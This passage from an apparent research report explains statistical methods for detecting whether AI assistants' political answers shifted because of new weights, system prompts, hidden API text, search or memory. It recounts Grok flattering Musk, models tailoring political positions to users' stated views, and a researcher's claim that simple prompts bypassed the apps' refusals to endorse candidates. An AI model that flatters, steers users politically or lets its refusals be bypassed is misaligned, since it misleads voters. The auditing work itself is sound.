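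A more basic problem is that the controls in all three experiments compared a prompt only with an identical copy of itself. None added a harmless sentence of similar length. The test may therefore have detected the political or religious slant, or only that the prompt had grown longer and given the model a persona. In the paper's own example about abortion, the neutral prompt produced bulleted lists of common ground and disagreements, while the biased one produced paragraphs that began "I believe". The change of format alone might have triggered an alarm. Kröger and Barkett acknowledge that the test is very sensitive, and cite Levin and colleagues' finding that even typing errors in a system prompt can produce a detectable difference.

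The p-value from this test does not show the direction of a shift or its political importance, so an alarm is a reason to read and score the answers. Someone who checks 20 topics every week at the 5% threshold should also expect about one false alarm a week, even if the assistant never changes.

### Does an API still serve the same model?

Other tests let programmers check whether they are getting the model they pay for. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares answers from an API with answers from a trusted reference, which can be a downloaded copy of the weights or the same API on an earlier date. The null hypothesis is that both give the same distribution of answers to a fixed set of prompts.

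Their measure of similarity between two answers is the number of positions at which both have the same token. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is

(average similarity within sample 1) + (average similarity within sample 2) − 2 × (average similarity between the samples).

The test statistic is close to zero if both samples come from the same model, and larger if answers resemble others in their own sample more than those in the other sample. Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 fragments of Wikipedia text and collected an average of ten answers per fragment, or 250 in all. The test's median power against altered copies of a model, such as compressed ones, was 77.4% at the 5% threshold. They then used a stricter 1% threshold to test 31 commercial endpoints (addresses where hosting companies offer a model) for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11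 failed. Perplexity failed every test, and it later served a compressed version of R1 1776.

In one of their experiments, they trained a Llama model further on programming examples, and the test often detected the change in the model's continuations of Wikipedia text. Retraining on one subject can leave traces in answers on others, so a political auditor can look for signs of retraining without asking about politics. However, a change in the Wikipedia continuations does not show that the model's politics have shifted.

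In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), the test detected compressed versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time. Two copies of the same model could also test as different because they ran on different serving software.

#### Tracking token probabilities

Along with the answer, some APIs return the log probabilities of the most likely next tokens, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model computed before the software drew a token. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent models the single letter "x" and requested one token in reply. The log probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so a tester has to compare averages from two occasions. The null hypothesis is that the values come from the same distribution both times. The test statistic is the absolute difference between a token's mean log probabilities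 on the two occasions, averaged across tokens. Shuffling the values between the two occasions gives the p-value.

With ten requests per occasion, the log-probability method had an AUC of 0.915. AUC is the probability that a changed model gets a higher test score than an unchanged one, and guessing would give 0.5. Model equality testing had an AUC of 0.670 on the same altered models, many of which differed only slightly from the originals. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 with the log-probability method and $146 with model equality testing.

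Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes. One was in xAI's grok-4, sometime between July and October. The method does not distinguish between causes, so this could have been the promised fix for the searches for Musk's views, new hardware, or hidden text. xAI did not reply when the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes.

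They found no changes in OpenAI's 19 endpoints, including the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which they followed from June to December. This is some of the best outside evidence that a company kept a dated snapshot fixed.

#### Prompts on the border between two answers

Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. For the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses *border inputs*, prompts for which the two most likely next tokens are tied or nearly tied. At temperature 0, a model normally gives the same first token every time. On a border input, the first token varies, and a tiny change in the weights can break the tie. The tester finds border inputs by sending short random inputs three times each and keeping those that get more than one answer.

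The null hypothesis is that the model has not changed, in which case the same tokens should keep appearing. The simplest rule is to raise an alarm if a token from one batch is missing from the other. But if two tokens are equally likely, three new answers will all be the same 2 × (½)³ = 25% of the time, so this rule would raise far too many false alarms. The method therefore uses five border inputs and averages the differences in token frequencies. After 50 reference answers per prompt, each check takes 15 requests. This version reached an AUC of 0.9 for about $2.20 per year of hourly checks, while model equality testing reached 0.61 at the same cost.

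Monitoring 53 endpoints for 23 days revealed eight lasting changes. One of them is confirmed in the public log of the hosting company Together AI, which shows that on 29 January 2026 the company began redirecting requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

#### Repeated checks and harmless changes

Monitoring needs protection against the false alarms that accumulate over many checks. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, combine successive p-values into *e-values*. An e-value measures evidence against the null hypothesis that nothing has changed. Its expected value is at most 1 when that hypothesis is true, so a tester can keep adding evidence and stop at any time. Their system sends 800 short requests every few hours and compares embeddings of the answers with a baseline.

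In trials it detected a new model, new serving software and compression at the first check after the change. It needed 18 checks to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In December 2025 it also flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail, which confirmed that a machine had failed and that the company had switched hardware providers. The alarm was correct, but the model had not been retrained.

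### Telling a new model from a new prompt

To trace a shift to its source, a test must respond to one kind of change and ignore others. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, show how easily a new prompt can look like a new model. Their test has a model pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, because models differ in which options they pick most often. It uses five such questions with 50 answers each, and compares the counts with 1,000 stored answers per question from a trusted source. A chi-squared test measures how far the counts depart from what would be expected under the null hypothesis, which is again that the distributions are the same. This gives a p-value for each question, and a formula combines the five.

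With these 250 requests, which cost less than five cents, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time for each of the four models that Miao and colleagues examined most closely. But when they gave GPT-6 Sol a persona or a long, neutral context without changing its weights, the test rejected it every time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was less sensitive and passed at least 69% of the tests after minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt. A tester who gets an alarm from an API that supposedly adds no prompt therefore cannot rule out that the provider has added hidden text.

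*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this by comparing models' tool choices instead of their text. The test offers a model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendar programs, and records which one it calls. Training gives each model its own preferences, and a system prompt on another subject seldom changes them. The null hypothesis is that the suspect and reference models choose tools with the same frequencies, and the statistic is the squared distance between those frequencies. With 20 situations and 50 answers to each, the test distinguished all 630 pairs of different models and raised no false alarms in 36 comparisons of a model with itself.

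When Wang and colleagues added system prompts to unchanged models, their test raised false alarms in 7% of cases, model equality testing in 67%, and the rank-based uniformity test in 53%. *DiFR* (2025) explains that the rank-based test takes one API answer per prompt and typically 100 from a local copy of the model, then checks how highly the local copy ranks the tokens in the API's answer. If the two models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly.

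Running both kinds of test on one endpoint is more informative than running either alone. If model equality testing flags a difference and the tool test does not, a hidden prompt is a likely explanation. Wang and colleagues found such disagreements on commercial endpoints, where token counts also suggested that providers had added text.

However, the 630 pairs were of distinct models, and most pairs differed much more than one assistant would before and after political retraining. Such retraining might not change a model's choice of calendar program. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes another deliberately selective test, which flagged a small temperature change only 8% of the time but responded strongly to a different base model. Selective tests are good at dismissing harmless changes, but for the same reason they may miss a subtle change in the weights.

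### Is a known prompt in use?

Levin and colleagues designed Prompt Detective for companies that suspect a competitor of copying their system prompt. The company runs its prompt on a reference model and compares the answers with those of the suspected service. The null hypothesis is that both use the same prompt. If both run the same model, a low p-value is evidence that the prompts differ. A high p-value means only that the test found no difference, and does not prove that the service uses the company's prompt.

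A political auditor could use such a test to check whether an assistant is running its published prompt. On 8 July 2025, a tester could have run xAI's published prompt through the API and compared the answers with the reply bot's. The bot was running old instructions missing from the repository, and these would probably have produced a detectable difference within hours, four days before xAI disclosed them. But the tester would have needed access to the bot's exact model and many repeated answers from a public account. Search results or a filter could also have caused the difference.

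In *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) reverse the null hypothesis, assuming that the service uses an unrelated prompt. For each question, they measure how similar the service's answers are to answers produced with the known prompt, then subtract their similarity to answers produced with an unrelated prompt on the same subject. If the result is positive for most questions, they conclude that the service uses the known prompt or a copy of it. They recommend 25 questions with three answers each. The test's AUC was 0.876 when both prompts ran on the same model and averaged 0.725 when they ran on different models.

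The method recognised a copied prompt 78.6% of the time from a single question. A majority vote over 25 questions would raise this above 99.9% if the questions were independent, but Chen and colleagues note that they are somewhat correlated. The method can also be easy to defeat. On a task with short answers, adding one sentence that asked for a formal academic tone reduced the AUC from 0.978 to 0.547, barely better than guessing.

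The copies in this study were paraphrases, and the method is meant to treat a reworded prompt as the same prompt. It would therefore be a poor way to find a single new political line in a long prompt. Prompt Detective is more sensitive and better suited to that task. The method could help check whether a product still uses roughly the prompt its developer published a year ago.

### Combining the tests to narrow down the source

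A tester can monitor a developer's API with no system prompt while asking the consumer product political questions. Answers may change in the API only, the product only, both, or neither, and each result supports a different conclusion.

| Prompt-free API | Product's political answers | First explanation to check |
|---|---|---|
| **No change found** | changed | the system prompt, search, filters or memory |
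| **Changed** | changed | new weights, possibly together with a new prompt |
| **Changed** | no change found | new weights or serving software with little political effect, or a product that runs on another model |
| **No change found** | no change found | no shift to explain |

The first row supports an explanation outside the weights only if the API and the product run the same weights. The result would look the same if the developer had moved the product to a new model and left the old one in the API. Wyatt Walls suspected an early switch of this kind in Grok's reply bot in July 2025.

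Miao and colleagues offer a partial check, a method that compares stored answers from several candidate models and picks the model that best explains a new set of answers. In simulations, it identified the correct model 98% of the time with only five answers per question. Since a system prompt can distort the answers, a tester would have to record each candidate's answers under the product's own system prompt, as far as it is known.

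A "no change" result is also stronger evidence when the test has more power. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer retrained the model, and uses a test that detects 77% of retrainings and has a false alarm rate of 5%. If the test finds no change, the probability of retraining falls to 0.23 / (0.23 + 0.95), or 19%. With a test that detects 97%, it falls to 3%. The most sensitive methods are therefore best for the API, even though they also respond to hardware changes. A consumer chat window shows only text, not log probabilities, so testers there have to rely on political questions and a test like Prompt Detective.

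If the result falls in the first row, the tester can check whether search results were responsible by comparing answers the product gave with search turned off before and after the shift. If the developer publishes its prompts, the tester can also replay the old and new ones through the unchanged API. A replay that reproduces the shift in direction and size is strong evidence that the prompt caused it. Otherwise, the cause could still be an unpublished prompt, a filter or a different model.

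All of these tests require a baseline from before the shift. With hourly log probabilities for Grok 3 from early July 2025, outsiders could have checked part of xAI's statement that the failure of 8 July was independent of the underlying model. A tester who started on 9 July could have measured only the period after the failure.

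## From late 2025 to the 2026 midterms: new releases, hidden API text and search

xAI launched Grok 4.1 in mid-November 2025, and within days its bot on X was praising Elon Musk to an absurd degree. Among other things, it rated him fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning that users had worded their questions to trick the bot. That may explain some of the replies, since a leading question can draw flattery from most models. It doesn't explain why Grok was so easy to lead on this one subject.

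No published test appears to have shown which part of the product caused Grok's praise of Musk. The dates don't identify the cause, because xAI issued the Grok 4.1 model card on 17 November and last changed its public prompts on 18 November, so users got the new weights and the new prompt almost together. A tester could have asked Grok 4.1 to compare James with Musk and with several other rich executives, first with no system prompt and then with the prompts from before and after 18 November. If the answers without a system prompt had praised only Musk, the cause would probably have been the weights or text that xAI adds to API requests. Grok 4 had already looked up Musk's opinions in July, and xAI had promised to fix that in the model. The praise may have been left over from that behaviour, but that is a guess.

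### Timoneda's audit of six systems

In September 2026, Timoneda reported a much larger test, which also compared two Grok releases. It consisted of 7,500 conversations with six systems about abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and, as a control, pineapple on pizza.

In most of the conversations, a scripted user chats about the topic for seven messages while revealing a view. The user then asks a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and presses twice for a direct answer. Scripts on the same topic differ only in the user's views. Two language models judged whether each answer took a position and, if so, rated that position on a scale from 0 to 10. On abortion, 0 means illegal in all cases and 10 means legal in all cases.

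The systems treated the same users very differently. GPT-5.5 refused to answer on abortion only 7% of the time, and its average answer ranged from 8.40 for strongly liberal users to 4.82 for strongly conservative ones. Google's Gemma 4 refused all 900 times. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and in about 3% of its answers to everyone else. Grok 4.3 refused 85% of the time, but when it answered, it agreed with conservatives and gave liberals answers near the middle. All six systems adapted to users' tastes in pizza, so Timoneda concludes that their restraint on politics is due to policy and not a lack of ability.

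Users' views on abortion also affected Grok's answers on a new subject. At the end of the abortion conversations, the user asked whether people should have free access to guns. With strongly anti-abortion users, Grok took a position in 46 answers, and 16 of those were just "Yes". It never gave that one-word answer to users who supported abortion rights. The two judges scored the one-word answers differently, and the effect is not statistically significant using Claude's scores alone, but the raw counts don't depend on either judge.

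The method of access makes it doubtful that the study measured the products people use, as Timoneda says it did. Claude, GPT and Grok answered through their developers' APIs, and the input at each turn was the conversation so far. These calls therefore had nearly no system prompt and lacked the apps' own instructions and stored memories. Timoneda ran Gemma, Mistral Small 3.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash locally. Gemma is a related but different model from the Gemini model in Google's app, so its 900 refusals may be weak evidence about Gemini.

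### What changed between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3

Timoneda had saved 250 conversations about abortion with Grok 3 from early February 2026. They used the same scripts as the July conversations with Grok 4.3, so the two releases can be compared. The table gives the share of each release's answers that took a position, and the average position in those answers. GPT-5.5 was the only judge for this comparison.

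| User's views | Grok 3: answered | Grok 3: average | Grok 4.3: answered | Grok 4.3: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strongly liberal** | 23% | 9.24 | 29% | 4.41 |
| **Moderately liberal** | 29% | 5.05 | 15% | 5.05 |
| **Undecided** | 0% | none | 7% | 3.30 |
| **Moderately conservative** | 13% | 1.90 | 33% | 3.58 |
| **Strongly conservative** | 1% | 0.00 | 16% | 0.83 |

Timoneda says that the newer release leans significantly more conservative, and also that its average position stayed flat. The two statements refer to different averages. Among answers that took a position, the average fell from 5.74 for Grok 3 to 3.58 for Grok 4.3, a move of 2.2 points towards restricting abortion. If every refusal counts as a 5, the average fell by only 0.4 points, from 5.10 to 4.72, because most answers were refusals. Grok 3 took a position in only 100 of its 750 answers, and Grok 4.3 in 150.

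Part of that 2.2-point move comes from a change in which users Grok answered. Liberal users received 78 of Grok 3's 100 positions but only 66 of Grok 4.3's 150. If Grok 4.3 had answered the same mix of users as Grok 3, its average would have been 4.45, so about 1.3 points come from changes in Grok's answers and 0.9 from the change in users. As in the four-cell table, the split depends on which change is counted first, but the other order can't be calculated here because Grok 3 never gave an undecided user a position.

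The change in content was also uneven across users. Strongly liberal users used to hear that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases, but Grok 4.3 gave them a compromise instead. The average answer to moderately liberal users stayed the same. Answers to moderately conservative users became less restrictive, though Grok answered them far more often. "More conservative" is a fair summary of the total, but not every group's answers moved to the right. The averages also rest on small numbers, such as 34 and 44 answers for strongly liberal users, and answers from the same conversation tend to resemble each other.

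### Why two releases can't separate weights from prompt

Timoneda writes that the data show that Grok's behaviour changed, "not why". As with OpenAI's dated snapshots in 2023, the calls bypassed the consumer product, which rules out edits to that product's system prompt as the cause. But xAI could still have changed the model's weights between February and July, or any text it adds to API requests.

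In the four-cell table, the February conversations fall in the cell for old weights and old added text, and the July conversations in the cell for new weights and new added text. The two mixed cells are empty, and outside testers can't fill them because they can't read or swap the added text. Timoneda also notes that Grok 3 can no longer be queried, so no new conversations can be added to the old-weights row.

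If xAI releases Grok 3's weights, as Musk has promised, a tester could run the February scripts on them with no added text. If strongly liberal users again got answers averaging about 9, the old behaviour must have come from the weights. This would still not explain the July behaviour, which could come from Grok 4.3's weights or from text that xAI adds to every request. In October, another study found signs of such text in a later Grok.

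### Convovo's forced choice in 479 races

About two weeks before the US midterms of 3 November 2026, the research group Convovo and Cornell University professor Tapan Parikh asked two models to choose candidates. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) recalculated the main results from the group's published data and code.

On 21 October the researchers sent questions to GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 through the companies' APIs, with each company's own web search switched on. Each question named a race for Congress or governor but not the candidates. The researchers asked whom to vote for, demanded one name, and told the model not to hedge or list both sides without deciding. They asked about each of 479 races three times, which gave 1,437 answers per model. Another 27 races had unusual line-ups of candidates, and the researchers kept these separate.

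| Answer, with search on | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| **Democrat** | 1,082 | 86 |
| **Republican** | 29 | 952 |
| **Other** | 13 | 24 |
| **Refused** | 313 | 375 |

When GPT chose between the two main parties, it picked the Democrat 97.4% of the time, and Grok picked the Republican 91.7% of the time. They agreed in fewer than one race in ten. Both models were given the same races, so candidate quality can't explain the gap.

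The percentages leave out refusals and other candidates. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) presents the Grok figure as a share of races, but Republicans make up 66% of all Grok's answers, and Democrats make up 75% of GPT's. The instruction not to hedge probably affected the results too. As in Promptfoo's 2025 survey, it may have made the models choose when they would otherwise have avoided it, so the study measures which side a model picks when pressed, not how often it endorses a candidate unprompted.

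### The same questions with search off

The researchers then switched off web search. They ran one follow-up on 30 races and another on all 479, this time supplying the candidates' names and parties.

| Answer, with search off | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| **30 races: Democrat** | 24 | 3 |
| **30 races: Republican** | 1 | 0 |
| **30 races: refused** | 5 | 27 |
| **479 races, candidates named: refused all three times** | 43 | 441 |

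Begeek quotes Parikh as concluding that GPT's decision is largely made in advance, in its weights, while Grok's depends mostly on the pattern of searches, the search terms and the sources.

The evidence for the half about GPT is good. Without search, 24 of its 25 choices were Democrats, or 96%, almost the same share as with search. A sample of 25 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 80% to 99%, so search could still have some effect, but GPT plainly chooses Democrats without it. The remaining explanations are the weights and any text that OpenAI adds to API requests. The weights are the more likely source, because GPT models have leaned left in most tests since 2023, across many versions and several kinds of access.

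For Grok, the result shows more clearly that search affects *whether* it chooses than that it affects *which* party it chooses. Without search, Grok refused all three times in 441 races even when given the candidates' names, which mostly rules out the possibility that it refused because it didn't know who was running. With search on, it refused 375 times in total, so it refused all three times in at most 125 races.

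As 林 points out, however, that test both removed search and added the candidates' names and parties. Listing names should make it easier to choose, but party labels also make the question look more like a request for a partisan endorsement, which Grok might refuse. Asking the question with the names listed and search on would show which change mattered. If Grok went back to choosing Republicans, the missing search results caused the refusals.

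There is little evidence on which party Grok tends to choose without search. It picked three candidates, all Democrats. If Grok chose Democrats 8.3% of the time, as it did with search, the chance of three in a row would be below 0.1%. But Grok made a choice in only these three of 30 races, and they may have been unusual. Begeek reports that even with search on, Grok was more likely to choose the Democrat when the Republican was involved in a major controversy. The remaining 38 of the 479 races, in which Grok named someone at least once without search, would be a better sample.

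### What "search" covers

If Grok chose Republicans because of search, that still doesn't explain why its searches led there, since both models could look at the same public web.

Grok's answers cited X 41% of the time, a conservative Christian voter guide 39% of the time, and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, 23% of the time. Grok also used non-partisan databases such as Ballotpedia and VoteSmart. GPT relied mostly on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. GPT searched more often for candidates' positions on health care and abortion, and Grok for their positions on immigration, taxes, energy and crime. In some races, GPT searched for the Democrat but not the Republican.

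At least three steps could produce this pattern: the model writes the search terms, a company's search service decides which pages to return, and the model decides which of those pages to use. The model's weights shape the first and third steps, so a model that has learned in training to check crime policy and trust church voter guides would show a Republican lean only when it can search. Parikh's test would then attribute the lean to "search", although retraining the model could remove it and switching search engines might not. IBTimes UK reports that GPT relied on outlets that have content partnerships with OpenAI, so a new contract might also change which sources it uses without any change to the weights or the prompt.

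Swapping the pages each model reads would help to tell these apart. Convovo published the sources behind each answer, so a tester could switch off search, paste the pages GPT had used into Grok's request, and ask for a choice, then do the reverse. Suppose, hypothetically, that Grok picks Republicans 90% of the time with its own pages and 20% with GPT's. The pages would then account for most of its lean, and the next step would be to find out who or what selected them. If Grok still picked Republicans 85% of the time with GPT's pages, the lean would come from how it processes them, and search would only have made it more likely to answer.

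### The 1,240 tokens that outsiders can't read

The Convovo researchers added no system prompt, but each request to Grok contained about 1,240 more input tokens than they had sent. They could not see or remove this text. At the usual ratio of tokens to words in English, it would be roughly 900 words, as long as many complete system prompts.

The hidden text may be a harmless description of the search tool, which a model needs before it can use the tool and which can be long. It may also contain rules on elections, sources or controversial topics. Two simple checks would help distinguish these possibilities. The first is to compare the number of extra tokens with search on and off, since a tool description should disappear when the tool is off. The second is to compare the number of extra tokens with the length of the prefix for API requests that xAI published in 2025. A close match would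 suggest that the old prefix is still in use, though different texts can have the same length.

If xAI sent the same hidden text in both conditions, the comparison between search on and search off is sound, and search did change Grok's behaviour. The hidden text weakens Parikh's conclusion only in that it could be the reason Grok searches as it does, or refuses when it can't search. An instruction to answer political questions only from current sources would produce nearly the pattern that Convovo found. The data therefore don't rule out a slant in Grok's weights or show that xAI wrote one into the hidden text.

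It also affects other prompt-free tests of Grok, including Timoneda's. If xAI can edit 900 words of hidden text at any time, a change in the answers is no longer enough to show that the weights changed. Anyone who monitors Grok's API should record the token count along with the answers. A jump from 1,240 to 1,600 tokens on the day of a political shift would strongly suggest a prompt edit, even though nobody outside xAI could read the new text.

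### OpenAI's objection, and the apps that refused

OpenAI objected that a test of the API doesn't represent the experience of using ChatGPT, which it says it designed to stay objective by default. Convovo's results support the point about the API, since the ChatGPT and Grok apps both refused to choose when the researchers asked them the same question.

The objection is right about ordinary users, since somebody who typed the question into ChatGPT in October would not have been told to vote for a Democrat. But the API result may still be relevant to ChatGPT. If the app runs on the same or similar weights, something in the product is suppressing a preference that is still there. Parikh also told reporters that simple prompts bypassed the apps' safeguards, and that the apps' recommendations then resembled those from the API. This is weaker evidence than the main study, because a prompt written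 to defeat a safeguard may itself influence the recommendation.

The gap between app and API shows how an interaction could arise. Suppose both apps refuse because a line in the system prompt forbids endorsements, and both companies delete that line on the same day. The edit is identical and politically neutral, but ChatGPT would start recommending Democrats and Grok would start recommending Republicans. The deletion would have caused both shifts, since neither would have happened without it, but their direction would come from GPT's weights in one case and from Grok's searches or the hidden text in the other. A tester who read only the two prompts could not explain why the assistants had shifted in opposite directions.

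Convovo tested both models at one point in time, so its results are evidence about the source of a lean, not about a change. If Parikh is right, a later test should find that Grok's choices through the API are sensitive to changes in the web, such as a voter guide going offline after the election, while GPT's stay the same until OpenAI retrains the model.

### Search results as a source of shifts

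Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, traced what five models searched for, found and cited when asked about the 2026 Senate races. Their summary says that Grok "loves reading the New York Times" and that Claude relies on Wikipedia. The New York Times is a very different source from the church voter guide and Turning Point Action, but both findings can be true, because a demand for one name may lead a model to voter guides, while a question about the state of a race may lead it to newspapers. One kind of question is therefore not enough to describe Grok's sources in general. Trackers face the same problem, because rewording a questionnaire can change what the model reads as well as how it replies.

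Stanford APARC's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* covers Japan's Lower House election in February 2026. It reports that five AI models recommended the Japanese Communist Party to voters with left-leaning policy positions, and attributes the results to which sources the models could access. The study used 36,300 queries from invented voters who differed in sex, region and policy views. It included one Grok model in two setups, one that could search only the web and another that could also search X. This is a good way to isolate the effect of a source, because the model is the same in both setups and only the sources it can search differ.

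An audit of election answers should save the search terms and the text of the retrieved pages, because a later search can't show the web as it was. The tester can then give the saved pages to the new assistant and see whether it repeats the old answers.

### Memory: the same question from 160 accounts

API tests also leave out what an assistant has stored about its user. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) reports a test that a Princeton team ran through users' own accounts. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, the team recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. A browser extension used each participant's account to send ChatGPT questions about the Senate candidates, the Trump administration, local election news and how to vote.

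The extension sent every question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 then rated the slant of each answer from −3 (favouring the Democratic side) to +3 (favouring the Republican side). They received the four answers in random order, with no indication of which ones had used memory.

Asking twice in each setting provides the noise baseline. In a hypothetical case, one user's answers score −3 and −2 with memory on, and −1 and 0 with memory off. The four possible gaps between an answer with memory and one without are 2, 3, 1 and 2 points, an average of 2. Two answers in the same setting differ by 1 point, so the effect of memory is 2 minus 1, or 1 point. Without the repeated answers, a tester would have attributed all 2 points to memory, including the 1 point that is ordinary variation.

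The actual effect was far smaller. Memory widened the gap between answers by 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. On average, the answers moved towards the participant's own party by 0.10 standard deviations. The first result is very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001), and the second is less certain (p < 0.05). The team had asked participants about their politics separately and never gave ChatGPT their replies, so any adaptation must have come from information already in their accounts.

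Some individual answers moved by many times the average effect, including two that the team chose as illustrations. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 without memory. With memory, the answer was rated −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. For a Republican in Ohio who asked about drug costs, the rating went from −1.5 without memory to 0 with it.

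The judges found only two outright endorsements in 576 answers to questions about how to vote, both with memory on. This supports OpenAI's claim about how ChatGPT normally behaves. In Convovo's API test, GPT named a candidate in 78% of its answers, but Convovo ordered it to choose and the Princeton questions did not. That difference in wording explains an unknown part of the gap.

It is less clear how the slant enters the answers. The Algorithms+Elections Project attributes it to what the answers emphasise, and finds no substantial differences in sources or tone. But *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026) quotes a passage from the same study reporting that answers with memory differed significantly in structure, such as by citing government websites. The project team calls the analysis preliminary and warns that the numbers may change.

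The comparison probably understates how much ChatGPT adapts to its users. With memory off, a model often still has access to the account holder's full name, approximate location and some usage data, so the "off" answers are not anonymous. The participants may also be unusual, since they agreed to install an extension that reads their chats. However, each person's answers came from the same account over only four days, which removes most of the differences that confound comparisons between people or between months.

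An effect of 0.1 points matters to anyone measuring shifts, even if it would hardly matter to one voter's view of ChatGPT. Each account's memory grows between tests, and OpenAI can change the memory system for everybody. If such a change doubled the effect, answers to Democrats would move left and answers to Republicans would move right. The average would stay the same in a panel with equal numbers of both, and monitoring the prompt-free API would show no change either.
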